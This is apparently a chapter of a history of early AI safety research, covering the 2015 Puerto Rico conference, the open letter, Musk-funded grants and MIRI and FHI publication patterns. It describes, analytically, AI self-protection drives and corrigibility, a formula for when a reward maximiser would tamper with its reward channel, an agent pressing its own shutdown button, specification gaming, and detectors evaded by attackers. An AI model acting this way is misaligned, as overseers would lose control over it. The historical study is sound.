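Christiano was one of the 79 people who attended a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute organised it and Jaan Tallinn paid for it, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The organisers wanted leading AI researchers to talk with each other and with experts in economics, law and ethics about which research would help make AI beneficial. They excluded journalists, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. The programme, the attendees' names and the documents that followed are public, but most of the arguments made there are not.

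### Who went to San Juan

The scientific committee had 11 members, including Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, Selman and all three founders of DeepMind, but nobody from MIRI or FHI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists one session on economics, one on law and two on advanced AI itself, both on the Sunday. In the morning session that day, Hassabis, Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious and Tom Mitchell, the first head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, spoke about how and when people might create human-level AI.

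The late afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and Legg and Yudkowsky joined a panel on superintelligence with Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics, and the novelist Vernor Vinge. Little more than a year earlier, Yudkowsky had asked Steinhardt whether neural networks had lost. Legg was a founder of DeepMind, which had taught neural networks to play Atari games.

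The people named in the group photograph include four from MIRI, six from FHI, four from DeepMind and six from other parts of Google. Orseau, Evans, Steinhardt and Krakovna are also named, as is Hibbard, who had quarrelled with Yudkowsky in 2006. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, gave one of the opening talks. Deep learning had fewer representatives. Ilya Sutskever was there, but neither the photograph nor the participants' biographies include Hinton, Bengio or LeCun.

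### The letter

The institute published an open letter on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, and by the end of the year the letter had over 8,600 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. The signatories agreed that AI was advancing steadily and could bring huge benefits. They recommended research to make it robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and cited Horvitz and Selman's panel of 2008–09 as a precedent. The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but does not use the words "risk", "extinction" or "superintelligence".

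This wording attracted people who disagreed about much else. Yudkowsky, Soares, Bostrom and Armstrong signed, as did Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, although Bengio also sent his research group an article criticising the letter. Horvitz signed too, despite doubting that people would ever lose control of AI. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the signer thought AI was.

### The research priorities

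The letter came with a longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which drew on suggestions from people at the conference. It divided the technical work into verification, validity, security and control. A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate all four.

Verification means proving that a system meets a formal requirement, usually under some assumption about its surroundings. An engineer might prove that a robot will never fall downstairs if its sensor detects every edge. The proof doesn't apply if the sensor misses the top step on a dark carpet.

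Validity concerns whether the requirement was the right one. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot must clean up as much dirt as possible. If there are 100 grams of dust on the floor, the robot scores 100 for cleaning it once. If it then dumps the dust out and cleans it up again nine times, it scores 1,000, but the floor is no cleaner. The requirement should have been based on how clean the floor is instead of how much dirt the robot collects. Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody can prove a requirement correct in this sense, because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

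Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the robot. Control means making sure its owner can still step in if the robot has started work and turns out to be badly designed.

Russell and colleagues warned that verification is harder for systems that learn. The usual statistical guarantees require impractically large numbers of examples and, as Yudkowsky had told Steinhardt, cover only cases like the ones tested. Their document treats the same objection as a research problem and cites work on verifying neural networks.

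The long-term part is about systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argued that the chance of such systems only had to be more than negligible to justify research, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. They did not argue that such systems were likely. They noted that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The Rutherford example is a good answer to Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison with insurance is less exact, since an insurer pays out after a fire but research may find nothing useful.

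This part includes several of MIRI's research problems. One, which Fallenstein and Soares had worked on in 2014, is how a system that rewrites itself could verify its successor, given that Gödel's theorem prevents a powerful proof system from proving that another like itself is reliable. In discussing control, Russell and colleagues repeated Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to protect themselves. They used MIRI's word "corrigible" for systems without this tendency, citing *Corrigibility*, and recommended both theoretical and practical work on them. The leaders of several AI laboratories had thus publicly supported a document that recommended research MIRI had begun, though probably few of the 8,600 signatories read this part.

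### Too mild or too alarming

Bengio and Yudkowsky could both sign the first open letter, but one complaint is that it committed nobody to anything, since hardly anyone wants AI that does what people don't want. Researchers were also willing to support more specific demands. In July, Russell and Toby Walsh presented a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons and collected about 21,000 signatures by the end of the year.

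But the first letter's mildness helped to attract funding. On 15 January, CSER (2015) announced that Musk was giving $10 million for research, most of it for technical work on AI. Musk explained, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Three months earlier he had compared building AI to summoning a demon, so he must have needed little persuading, but the researchers' names gave him reason to think that competent people would spend the money.

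Other critics thought the campaign spread fear. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to people who raised alarms about AI, with Musk and Hawking as its main examples. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had already said when he announced the grants in July that the *Terminator* scenario distracted people from the real issues. The charge fits some of Musk's remarks and many of the headlines, but it is hard to find anything alarming in the letter.

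### The grants

The Future of Life Institute invited proposals on 22 January, and nearly 300 applicants requested a total of about $105 million. It announced 37 winners on 1 July. Its annual report put the total awarded at $7.1 million, though the individual grants listed there add up to $6.7 million. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a total of $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to supplement Musk's money.

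By far the largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. The second largest went to Russell for work on value alignment. Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova received $275,000 to study ethical principles for groups of people and machines that make decisions together, and Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 to study how learning systems fail.

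The table below sorts the grants by the main subject of each project's summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. A project counts as machine learning if it mainly studies how systems learn from data, experience or human behaviour, or how such systems go wrong. Projects mainly about other methods, such as planning, proof or explanation, count as other technical AI.

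| Main subject | Grants | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 10 | $1.69 million | Inferring human preferences; detecting unfamiliar inputs |
| Other technical AI | 13 | $2.11 million | Verifying aircraft software; robots that explain their actions |
| Policy, forecasting, meetings and training | 14 | $2.90 million | Autonomous weapons; the economics of automation |

Some grants were hard to classify. Christiano received $50,000 to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done, which is his approval idea reworded. His summary discusses predicting the operator but doesn't mention learning, so the grant appears in the table under other technical AI. Four more projects in that row involve some learning. Moving all five would raise the machine learning total to 15 grants and about $2.6 million.

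Deep learning received much less money. It was the main subject of only two of the 37 grant summaries, and those two grants came to $141,642, about 2% of the total. One of them, for $20,000, was the smallest grant awarded. It went to Kaj Sotala, an AI risk thinker and long-standing LessWrong contributor. He thought that the concepts deep networks learn resemble the ones psychologists find in people, and he proposed applying deep learning to moral concepts.

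Most of the winners were ordinary academics, so the low share does not show that AI risk thinkers were avoiding deep learning. Without the rejected proposals, it is impossible to tell whether few applicants proposed to study deep learning or the reviewers preferred other work. But some AI risk thinkers doubted that existing methods would last. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, received $119,670 to work out how to divide effort between near-term and long-term safety research. He wrote in his summary that "we do not expect" superintelligent systems to have the same architectures as those of 2015.

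The programme also funded both sides of a technical dispute. Fallenstein received $250,000 for MIRI's work on simple models of corrigible agents and on the mathematical foundations of safe ones. Fallenstein compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation of 1903, which describes how a rocket moves under ideal conditions and came decades before spaceflight. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge received $36,750 to write software for agents that reason about changes to themselves, using partial solutions that existed only on paper. Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss laboratory where Legg had studied, received $196,650 for a different approach. He thought proofs about such agents rest on unrealistic assumptions and don't prove "much at all". He wanted machines to change themselves in small, reversible steps, test each change against experience and drop the ones that failed. This is closer to how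 people improve trained systems, but testing only helps if it reveals a dangerous change before that change does serious harm.

### What three machine learning projects produced

Two of the machine learning grants supported research on inferring human preferences, including a paper by Evans and colleagues on inconsistent agents and work by Russell's group on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

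The third project was directly about deep learning. Fuxin Li received $121,642 to find out when a deep network will be wrong. Researchers had recently discovered that changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a network completely misidentify it. Most attempted defences aimed to make the network classify such images correctly. According to *AI Researcher Fuxin Li* (Kumar, 2016), Li's team tried to detect the images instead, because there are far more possible altered images than ordinary ones and no training set could cover all the altered ones.

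The detector compared the numbers that an image produced in the network's early layers with those from ordinary images. It did this in several stages, and an attacker would have to fool all of them. Given one altered and one ordinary image picked at random, the detector would rate the altered one as more suspicious over 96% of the time. It could catch 90% of altered images while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of ordinary ones. The team also found that replacing each pixel with the average of the three-by-three block around it repaired most of the altered images.

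A false alarm rate near 10% would be a nuisance in practice. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, then out of 100,000 images the detector would catch 90 of the 100 attacks but also flag up to 9,990 harmless pictures. Li's team had also tested only certain kinds of attack. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that attackers who knew how a detector worked could get past ten published methods, including those from Li's group. Still, Li's work was an experiment on trained networks funded by the first AI safety grants programme.

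### The other meetings of 2015

Later in January, the main American AI society held a workshop on AI and ethics at its annual conference in Texas. Soares and colleagues presented *Corrigibility* there, and Armstrong presented his paper on agents that manipulate their teachers. In December, NIPS, the main machine learning conference, included a symposium called "Algorithms Among Us: The Societal Impacts of Machine Learning". Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, who led AI research at a software company, helped organise it and spoke there.

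The workshop and the symposium got less attention than the Puerto Rico conference, but they are better evidence of contact with the field. The guests in San Juan had accepted an invitation from people who were worried about AI, whereas these two events were part of conferences that AI researchers attended anyway, and anyone there could come in and disagree.

### A beginning or a continuation

According to *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, Soares later described the Puerto Rico conference as a turning point because academics began to take the risks of AI seriously then. This seems right about academics in general. Open Philanthropy thought the call for proposals had led researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they could do about safety, and had made the subject more respectable. It also heard complaints from applicants, some of whom worried about who was on the review panel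 or disliked making the grants smaller to fund more projects.

The people at the centre of these events were already concerned with AI risk before 2015. Legg had been discussing the dangers of AI with colleagues for about ten years, and Russell had chaired a panel on them in 2013. Evans and colleagues published their paper in December 2015, only about three months after most of the funded projects were due to start, so they must have begun the research earlier. Some of the newcomers were also continuing existing work. Machine learning researchers already wanted to know why networks misread altered images, and the grant gave Li a new reason to study the problem.

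The record suggests that the AI risk thinkers approached the AI researchers first. Tallinn paid for the conference, Krakovna helped to organise it and Dewey helped to write the research priorities. They might have done this sooner, since most of the senior guests had worked in AI for decades and Horvitz and Selman's panel had reported in 2009, before DeepMind existed.

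## Where the papers appeared and how many concerned machine learning

*Corrigibility* and Armstrong's paper on agents that manipulate their teachers both appeared at a workshop, as papers about AI risk usually did. Large AI conferences have a main programme, whose reviewers reject most submissions, and workshops, which are smaller side meetings that are easier to get into. The main programmes that matter most here are those of AAAI, the conference of the main American AI society; UAI, which covers reasoning under uncertainty; and NIPS and ICML, the leading machine learning conferences.

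The table counts conference papers from the publication lists of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. It also includes Omohundro's paper on AI drives, the two by Ring and Orseau, and one by Abram Demski, who later worked at MIRI.

| Kind of meeting | Papers, 2008–2015 | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on computing and philosophy | 9 | 2009 (4), 2010 (5) |
| Artificial General Intelligence conference | 12 | 2008 (1), 2011 (4), 2012 (4), 2014 (1), 2015 (2) |
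| Workshops and symposia of AAAI and NIPS | 6 | 2014 (2), 2015 (4) |
| Main programmes of AAAI, UAI, NIPS and ICML | 0 | First papers in 2016 |

A full search of the proceedings might add a few papers but is unlikely to change the pattern. AI risk thinkers first presented their work to philosophers, then to a small conference for people who openly wanted to build human-level AI. Many researchers avoided even the term AGI, as Legg had noticed, so few of them would have seen papers there. In 2011 Orseau presented his knowledge-seeking agent at a conference on learning theory, which was closer to the mainstream. In 2015 MIRI also had papers at meetings on logic and on automated theorem proving.

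The count of zero covers only papers about AI risk. It excludes a 2009 NIPS paper on FHI's list, co-written by Owain Evans, about how people judge whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. That paper is ordinary cognitive science, though Evans later used similar methods to infer preferences.

The first main-programme papers came soon after the cut-off. In 2016 AAAI accepted the paper by Evans and colleagues on inconsistent agents, and UAI accepted three from the two institutes' lists. One was Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptible agents, and the other two, co-written by Jan Leike, were about ideal agents that no computer could run. UAI's reviewers were evidently willing to accept theory about idealised learners, so a lack of experiments cannot fully explain why no main-programme papers appeared earlier.

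Reputation was part of the explanation. In a June 2015 question-and-answer session, Soares said that journals had rejected several of MIRI's papers because of their "weird AI motivation". He did not say how many papers MIRI had sent to machine learning conferences. Much of MIRI's work was mathematical logic, which ICML would probably have rejected regardless of the motivation. Safety papers also remained rare at these conferences long after AI risk thinkers had taken up deep learning, making up about 0.3% of the papers accepted at three of the leading ones in 2019.

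### Sorting the publications of 2011 to 2015

MIRI lists 64 publications for these five years, and FHI lists 71. The table below sorts them by main subject. A trained system is one that somebody built, ran on data and measured, while an idealised learner may exist only in equations or a description. Papers with neither as their main subject count as having no learning system, including philosophy, forecasting and work on agents that reason from fixed knowledge.

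| List | Entries | No learning system | Idealised learner | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 64 | 52 (81%) | 12 (19%) | 0 |
| FHI | 71 | 65 (92%) | 4 (6%) | 2 (3%) |
| Both, counting each work once | 127 | 109 (86%) | 16 (13%) | 2 (2%) |

Some percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. Evans wrote both papers on trained systems. One is his doctoral thesis on inferring preferences, and the other is a NIPS workshop paper.

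The total for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is between 70 and 74 papers, depending on how one counts four items. FHI's main list includes one paper on AI forecasting twice. Its *Archived Papers* includes a 2012 report that the main list lacks, and dates a paper on AI races to 2013, while the main list dates it to 2016. The paper by Evans and colleagues on inconsistent agents came out in December 2015 but is listed under 2016.

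Another reason FHI's percentages are misleading is that only about 30 of its 71 entries concern AI. Many of the rest are about global health, population ethics or the risks of other technologies. Six of the AI entries, or about 20%, are about learning systems of some kind, which is almost the same as MIRI's 19%.

MIRI's 12 papers on idealised learners include Dewey's paper on a value learner, two papers by Hibbard, and one on a version of AIXI that can reason about other agents as powerful as itself. In 2013, the first full year after deep learning's success in image recognition, only one of MIRI's 22 publications was about a learner of any kind, compared with five of 14 in 2015.

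### Borderline papers

Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* discusses how to train a machine on labelled examples. In a 2015 workshop paper, Kaj Sotala asked how an AI could learn the fuzzy concepts that people use. MIRI announced his paper as work on safe autonomous AI. Both papers discuss machines that someone might train, but neither reports on an actual one, so the table classes them as work on idealised learners.

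Scott Garrabrant and colleagues filed a 2015 paper under machine learning on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference accepts them. The paper describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove, such as the statement that a number far too large to calculate begins with the digit 1. In many families of large numbers, about 30% do, so a good reasoner should settle on a probability near 30%. The algorithm learns from patterns, but Garrabrant and colleagues studied it by proving theorems about it, so it also counts as an idealised learner.

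Katja Grace's 2013 report for MIRI measured how fast algorithms had improved in six areas, one of which was machine learning. The table lists it under "no learning system" because it mostly covers other software, such as chess programs. If her report and the papers by Soares and Sotala all counted as work on trained systems, MIRI's total would rise from zero to three, or 5%.

FHI's *The Future of Employment* (2013) is a stranger case. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, trained a program on these judgments, and used it to rate 702 occupations. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. They used machine learning, but to study the job market rather than whether people can control AI. Armstrong's 2015 paper on a standard kind of reinforcement learning algorithm is also hard to classify, since he proved results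 about a method that engineers could run. Adding both papers, along with the December 2015 one by Evans and colleagues, would raise FHI's total from two to five.

Even the generous totals are small, but the lists are a poor guide to some people's work. Christiano wrote or co-wrote five of MIRI's entries for these years, all about logic or game theory. The list omits his essays on approval-directed agents, which were much closer to machine learning, because he published them online. It omits Steinhardt's 2015 essay on the safety of trained systems for the same reason. Counting entries also gives *Superintelligence* the same weight as a brief technical note, although far more people read the book.

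### Deep learning's share of mainstream research

A low count would mean little if deep learning had been equally rare in computing research generally. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) gives a rough comparison. It reports a search of computing papers on arXiv that found 15,602 deep learning papers and 115,587 others, so about 12% were deep learning. The average publication year was 2015.9 for the deep learning papers and 2013.6 for the others, so the share before 2016 must have been lower than 12%.

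According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the number of deep learning papers on arXiv grew almost sixfold in the five years to 2019. AI research of all kinds was also expanding on the site. In the collection behind *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), 94% of the AI papers date from after 2012 and 60% from after 2018. Some of this growth may come from researchers starting to post their papers there, so it probably overstates how fast the research itself grew.

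These figures don't show deep learning's share of AI papers for each year from 2011 to 2015, but 5% is a cautious guess for the whole period. MIRI and FHI together listed about 85 different works that were mostly about AI. At that rate, about four of them would have been mainly about deep learning, but none were. The difference would be larger in a comparison with NIPS or ICML, where nearly every paper is about learning.

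This comparison is harsh, since neither institute set out to do general AI research. A medical ethics group would not publish surgical techniques as often as a hospital. But it would need to know which operations surgeons were performing, and there is little evidence in the publication lists that either institute was studying the systems researchers were training.

### MIRI's priorities in 2014 and 2015

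MIRI's 2014 technical agenda partly explains the pattern. Soares and Fallenstein set out 14 problems, three of which concern learning from data or people. Two are the problems of ambiguous examples and of modelling operators, which Soares took up again in *The Value Learning Problem*. The third is how a machine could build a layered model of the world from its sensor readings. Most of the other problems concern logic, decision theory and self-modifying agents. The agenda does not mention neural networks or deep learning.

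Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that ordinary AI research would neglect, so they left out program verification, which they considered crucial but other researchers were already studying. They also wanted problems that people could not safely leave to future AI systems. They gave computer vision and language processing as examples of work that could be left to such systems, and these were two of the areas where deep learning was advancing fastest.

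So MIRI's low count reflects a deliberate choice. MIRI's criteria gave it a good reason not to build better image classifiers, but a weaker reason to ignore how such classifiers fail. Few people were studying the safety of trained systems in 2014, and ordinary research could not be relied on to make them safe, so the subject met at least some of the criteria.

The agenda did take the danger from practical systems seriously. Its main real example was a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein, like Yudkowsky, warned against relying on tests. They also thought people might reach superintelligence with "poorly understood heuristics", but that it was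 unlikely such a system could then be made safe. This fairly describes how AI later developed, though they did not connect it with any particular method.

When Soares became MIRI's director in June 2015, he described MIRI in *Taking the reins at MIRI* as moving towards the mainstream and mentioned close connections with industry teams and academic groups. In the question session later that month, he said the biggest change under his leadership would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". His measures of success included the number of papers in prestigious journals and conferences.

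He also acknowledged that MIRI was held back by having only three researchers, who had to run workshops, assess possible recruits and attend conferences as well as do research and write it up. He expected only a handful of peer-reviewed papers that year, with more and better ones from 2016. MIRI's list for 2016 has 12 entries, of which two were in UAI's main programme and three were at an AAAI workshop. That is an improvement, although with so few researchers one or two papers make a large difference.

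More contact with academics did not mean more engagement with machine learning. When a software developer who already knew some machine learning asked Soares what to study to help, Soares recommended set theory or type theory, a general AI textbook, probability, formal logic and causal diagrams. He did not suggest learning more about neural networks. Soares's goal for the next five years was a complete theory of an agent like AIXI that is part of the world it acts on.

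Another questioner asked whether MIRI's work would be irrelevant if mainstream AI succeeded by trial and error. Soares answered that he saw few routes to a good outcome, the most promising being to design an aligned AI from the beginning. He would rather have advanced AI in 10 years, built on solid theory, than in 20 years with "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". But MIRI could not choose for the rest of the world. If others built powerful AI by trial and error, someone would have to make those systems safe, and the subjects he had recommended would have been poor preparation.

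### What the LessWrong data can show

Forum posts might give a different picture from formal papers, because anyone could write one without persuading a reviewer. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest documented collection, with 707 papers on AI alignment from arXiv, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a site for technical discussion) and 28,259 posts from LessWrong. The paper used the LessWrong posts only as a baseline, so it did not count how many were about machine learning and does not settle whether forum posts differed from formal papers.

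In one analysis, the combined number of alignment papers on arXiv and posts on the Alignment Forum rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. But most early work appeared elsewhere. The Alignment Forum did not open until 2018, and only five of the 64 publications MIRI listed for 2011 to 2015 have an arXiv number. MIRI listed 22 publications for 2013 alone.

Kirchner and colleagues also used a program to sort the articles into five groups by the similarity of their titles and summaries. One group consisted mainly of theoretical work on the foundations of alignment, and they concluded that the field had begun with this work. Their conclusion agrees with the counts from MIRI's list but does not independently confirm them, because they chose their arXiv papers largely from later bibliographies, whose compilers may have remembered MIRI's work better than early essays about trained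 systems.

They also trained a program to recognise alignment papers, but it would not be accurate enough to sort the older forum posts. When given an alignment paper and an AI paper that alignment researchers had cited, it scored the alignment paper higher only about 75% of the time. LessWrong's topic tags are limited too, because the present system dates from 2020 and readers have had to label older posts in hindsight. A reliable count would require reading a random sample of posts from each year before 2016.

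In a long 2015 LessWrong post, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell argued that deep learning was a path to AGI and perhaps the only workable one. He thought LessWrong's founding texts relied too heavily on the theory that evolution gave the brain many specialised programs. In his view, the brain consists mostly of general learning machinery, and what it learns depends on the data it receives.

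Cannell's best evidence was an experiment published in 2000, in which researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed features typical of the visual areas and could support sight, though less well than the normal visual areas do. He also cited blind people who use visual parts of the brain to find their way by listening to echoes. He thought deep learning worked in a similar way, because much the same methods could learn to recognise pictures or speech, or to play Atari games.

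He estimated that one graphics chip could run a network with about 10 billion connections, while the brain has about 100 trillion. It would take about 10,000 chips to match the brain's total, which he thought could soon be within reach of a large organisation. By the early 2020s, companies were training language models on clusters of about that size. The calculation is crude, because a connection in an artificial network does much less than one in the brain, but it drew attention to computing power while MIRI was working on logic.

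On safety, Cannell reasoned that if data determines what a mind becomes, the natural way to control the result is to control the training. He proposed raising AIs in simulated worlds that contained no computers, recording their thoughts, and moving only the well-behaved designs to more realistic worlds. The AIs could not know they were in a simulation, or the test would be worthless. This has since become a practical problem, as recent models often suspect they are being tested. He accepted that his plan would still need a way to teach values, and suggested improving on inverse reinforcement learning by studying how people acquire values.

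The most detailed critic in the comments replied that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, that damage to one region can cause a very specific disability, and that many newborn animals can do complicated things. The critic also pointed out that deep networks needed enormous numbers of examples, such as a million pairs of translated sentences, while people learn from far fewer. Cannell answered that animals with small brains and short lives gain more from inborn skills, and that larger brains rely more on learning. He did not have a good answer about the amount of data, and language models are still trained on far more text than any person could read. But the method worked despite this inefficiency because companies could supply that much text.

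Cannell began his reply by saying he had been waiting for at least one somewhat critical response. LessWrong's readers were evidently willing to hear the case for deep learning in 2015, even from someone who thought the forum's founding texts were wrong about the mind.

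## Learning theory compared with deep learning practice

Engaging with machine learning can mean working on theory, by proving or arguing things about agents that learn, or taking part in practice, by training networks, studying what they do, and publishing with the people who build them. Jacob Cannell took deep networks seriously in 2015 without training any, while theorists at MIRI proved results about learners that no computer could run. Both were engaging with machine learning in some sense, so people can agree on what AI risk thinkers did and still disagree about whether they neglected the field.

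The table sorts the main strands of work up to the end of 2015.

| Strand | What it assumed about learning | Did anyone train anything? | Did it depend on neural networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky on smiling faces | Examples leave the concept open | No | No, though his example was a network |
| Legg and Hutter on universal intelligence | A perfect learner weighs every computable environment | Only small approximations, such as MC-AIXI | No |
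| Ring, Orseau and Hibbard on reward tampering | The agent already predicts its world very well | No | No |
| Dewey, Armstrong and Soares on value learning and corrigibility | The agent handles evidence about its goals correctly | No | No |
| Russell and Evans on inverse reinforcement learning | Behaviour reveals rewards, given a model of how people choose | Yes, small programs | No |
| Christiano on approval-directed agents | A learner can predict an overseer's ratings | Not before 2016 | No, but it suited them |
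| Steinhardt on the safety of trained systems | Learned systems often fail when the data change | No, he used other people's results | No |
| Legg and colleagues on Atari games | Pixels and a score are enough to learn a game | Yes | Yes |

Only the Atari work involved training neural networks, and its purpose was to make AI more capable. Practice also includes publishing where machine learning researchers will read the results, which safety researchers never fully adopted. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the field built its own channels for sharing knowledge, partly because people who expect AGI within two years are reluctant to spend time writing papers.

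### What proofs could show

Theorists could work out incentives that apply to any strong reward maximiser. In a general form of the delusion box example, an agent spends $k$ unrewarded steps taking over its reward channel and then collects the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Honest work earns an average of $r$ per step, and the agent plans $m$ steps ahead. Taking over the channel pays better when

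$$m - k > m r, \quad \text{or} \quad m > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

If the takeover needs 50 steps and honest work earns 0.9 per step, an agent that plans more than 500 steps ahead will tamper. If better protection makes the takeover need 100 steps, the threshold doubles to 1,000, so protection delays the problem without removing it. The inequality applies whether the agent is a neural network, is a logic program or uses a method not yet invented, provided that it maximises its total reward and knows it can reach the channel.

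A proof can also reveal a flaw in a design before anyone builds it. Soares and colleagues used a simple example with a coin and a shutdown button to show that an agent using utility indifference might press its own shutdown button. A network successfully trained to maximise the same formula would have the same flaw.

But all these results describe only what a maximiser would do if one existed. Nobody can prove from the definition of a maximiser that training a network will produce one.

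### What people had to find out by experiment

One such question is how networks generalise. Yudkowsky's counting argument showed that a huge number of concepts fit any set of labels, but it did not show which one a network would learn. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on 50,000 small photographs with random labels, and the networks memorised them all. When the labels were correct, networks of the same design also did well on photographs they had never seen. Theorists who had explained generalisation by limits on a learner's flexibility could not explain this result well.

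People also could not deduce what a network would represent internally. Researchers at Anthropic studied the internals of small language models and found components they called induction heads, which no engineer had designed and which emerged during training. An induction head finds the last place the current word appeared and predicts that the word that followed it there will come next. If a letter has mentioned "Ms Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Ms".

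The effect of scale also had to be measured. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Dario Amodei found that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, was roughly proportional to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of adjustable weights. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076}$, or about 0.84, as long as data and computing time don't run short. AIXI's equations don't give this exponent, and the team had to train many models to find it. The formula gives only the loss, so people had to test separately what a model with a given loss could do.

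Finally, nobody could calculate how much human text would teach a machine about human values. OpenAI's GPT-4o can explain fluently why all human lives have equal worth, but according to *What just happened?*, its stated preferences imply that it values a Nigerian life roughly 20 times as much as an American one. It isn't clear whether this preference comes from the text or from later training, and a model's answers to hypothetical choices may be a poor guide to what it would do. Still, it is hard to imagine a theorist in 2012 predicting the result.

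### Was theory the right choice at the time?

In 2015 Soares described MIRI's research as a search for problems that people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". If nobody can describe a safe agent that has unlimited computing power, faster computers and better networks will not help them do so. Looking for such problems is a sensible way to find gaps in understanding, and it works whichever method eventually leads to powerful AI.

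Working on theory was also a hedge against uncertainty about how AGI would be built. The arithmetic Christiano used to defend work on prosaic AGI also implies that research tied to a route with a one-in-five chance is only as worthwhile as general research if it would be five times as useful should that route be taken. That was hard to achieve in 2008, but each success of deep learning made its route seem more likely and so reduced how much more useful the research tied to it had to be.

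Deep learning had produced many successes by 2015. The network that won the 2012 image recognition contest left the right label out of its five guesses for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The 2015 winner did so for less than 4%. DeepMind had published its Atari program in 2013. David Krueger saw where this might lead without inside information, changing his mind in one afternoon of a free online course.

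Krueger's experience is good evidence that an outsider could see the promise of deep learning, but weaker evidence that anyone should have expected known methods to be enough for AGI. The view that they would be enough remained a minority one for years, even among experts. *What just happened?* describes a 2019 talk in which Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team that AGI might be about six years away. Apart from Legg, hardly anyone else at the company seems to have been sympathetic. DeepMind's leaders largely ignored OpenAI's first language models, and the few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to need a body, at least a simulated one.

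It would be unfair to blame MIRI for not believing in 2015 that deep learning would lead all the way to AGI, since most of DeepMind still doubted it in 2019. But regarding deep learning as a leading candidate was reason enough to study how networks fail, and Muehlhauser had told MIRI's critics in 2013 that the fastest route was probably a kluge based on machine learning.

### Ngo's opposite criticism

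Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, thinks safety researchers later became too close to machine learning. In *What just happened?*, his August 2026 history, he argues that they did much to speed up AI while describing their work as safety research.

At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to build much larger language models, partly because he wanted one that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. He led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics chips. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company. John Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind, where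 he and Jack Rae started the company's first large language model in 2020.

Christiano has argued that human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT's success, because OpenAI could have trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo replies that OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained on human feedback to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, as Beth Barnes pointed out to him, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please its raters.

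Some safety researchers defended rapid progress by saying it would use up easy improvements and so prevent a more sudden jump later. Ngo objects that they applied this argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, until almost nothing was left that could slow AI down later. He is sure that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended should not have great power, though he isn't sure that faster progress has been bad for the world.

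Ngo's other complaint is about the concepts machine learning researchers use. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he recalls that these researchers once had trouble even with the idea of giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language, because in their framework a designer sets an agent's goal through its reward function. Safety researchers spent years translating their ideas into that framework and sometimes confused themselves. For example, they began to describe an AI that learns the wrong goal as a case of "goal misgeneralization". Ngo thinks the term hides the real difficulty, which is that nobody has defined correct generalisation. He calls the push for engagement, including his own part in it, "a significant mistake", though he grants that machine learning researchers made safety researchers more precise and better read.

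### Replies to Ngo

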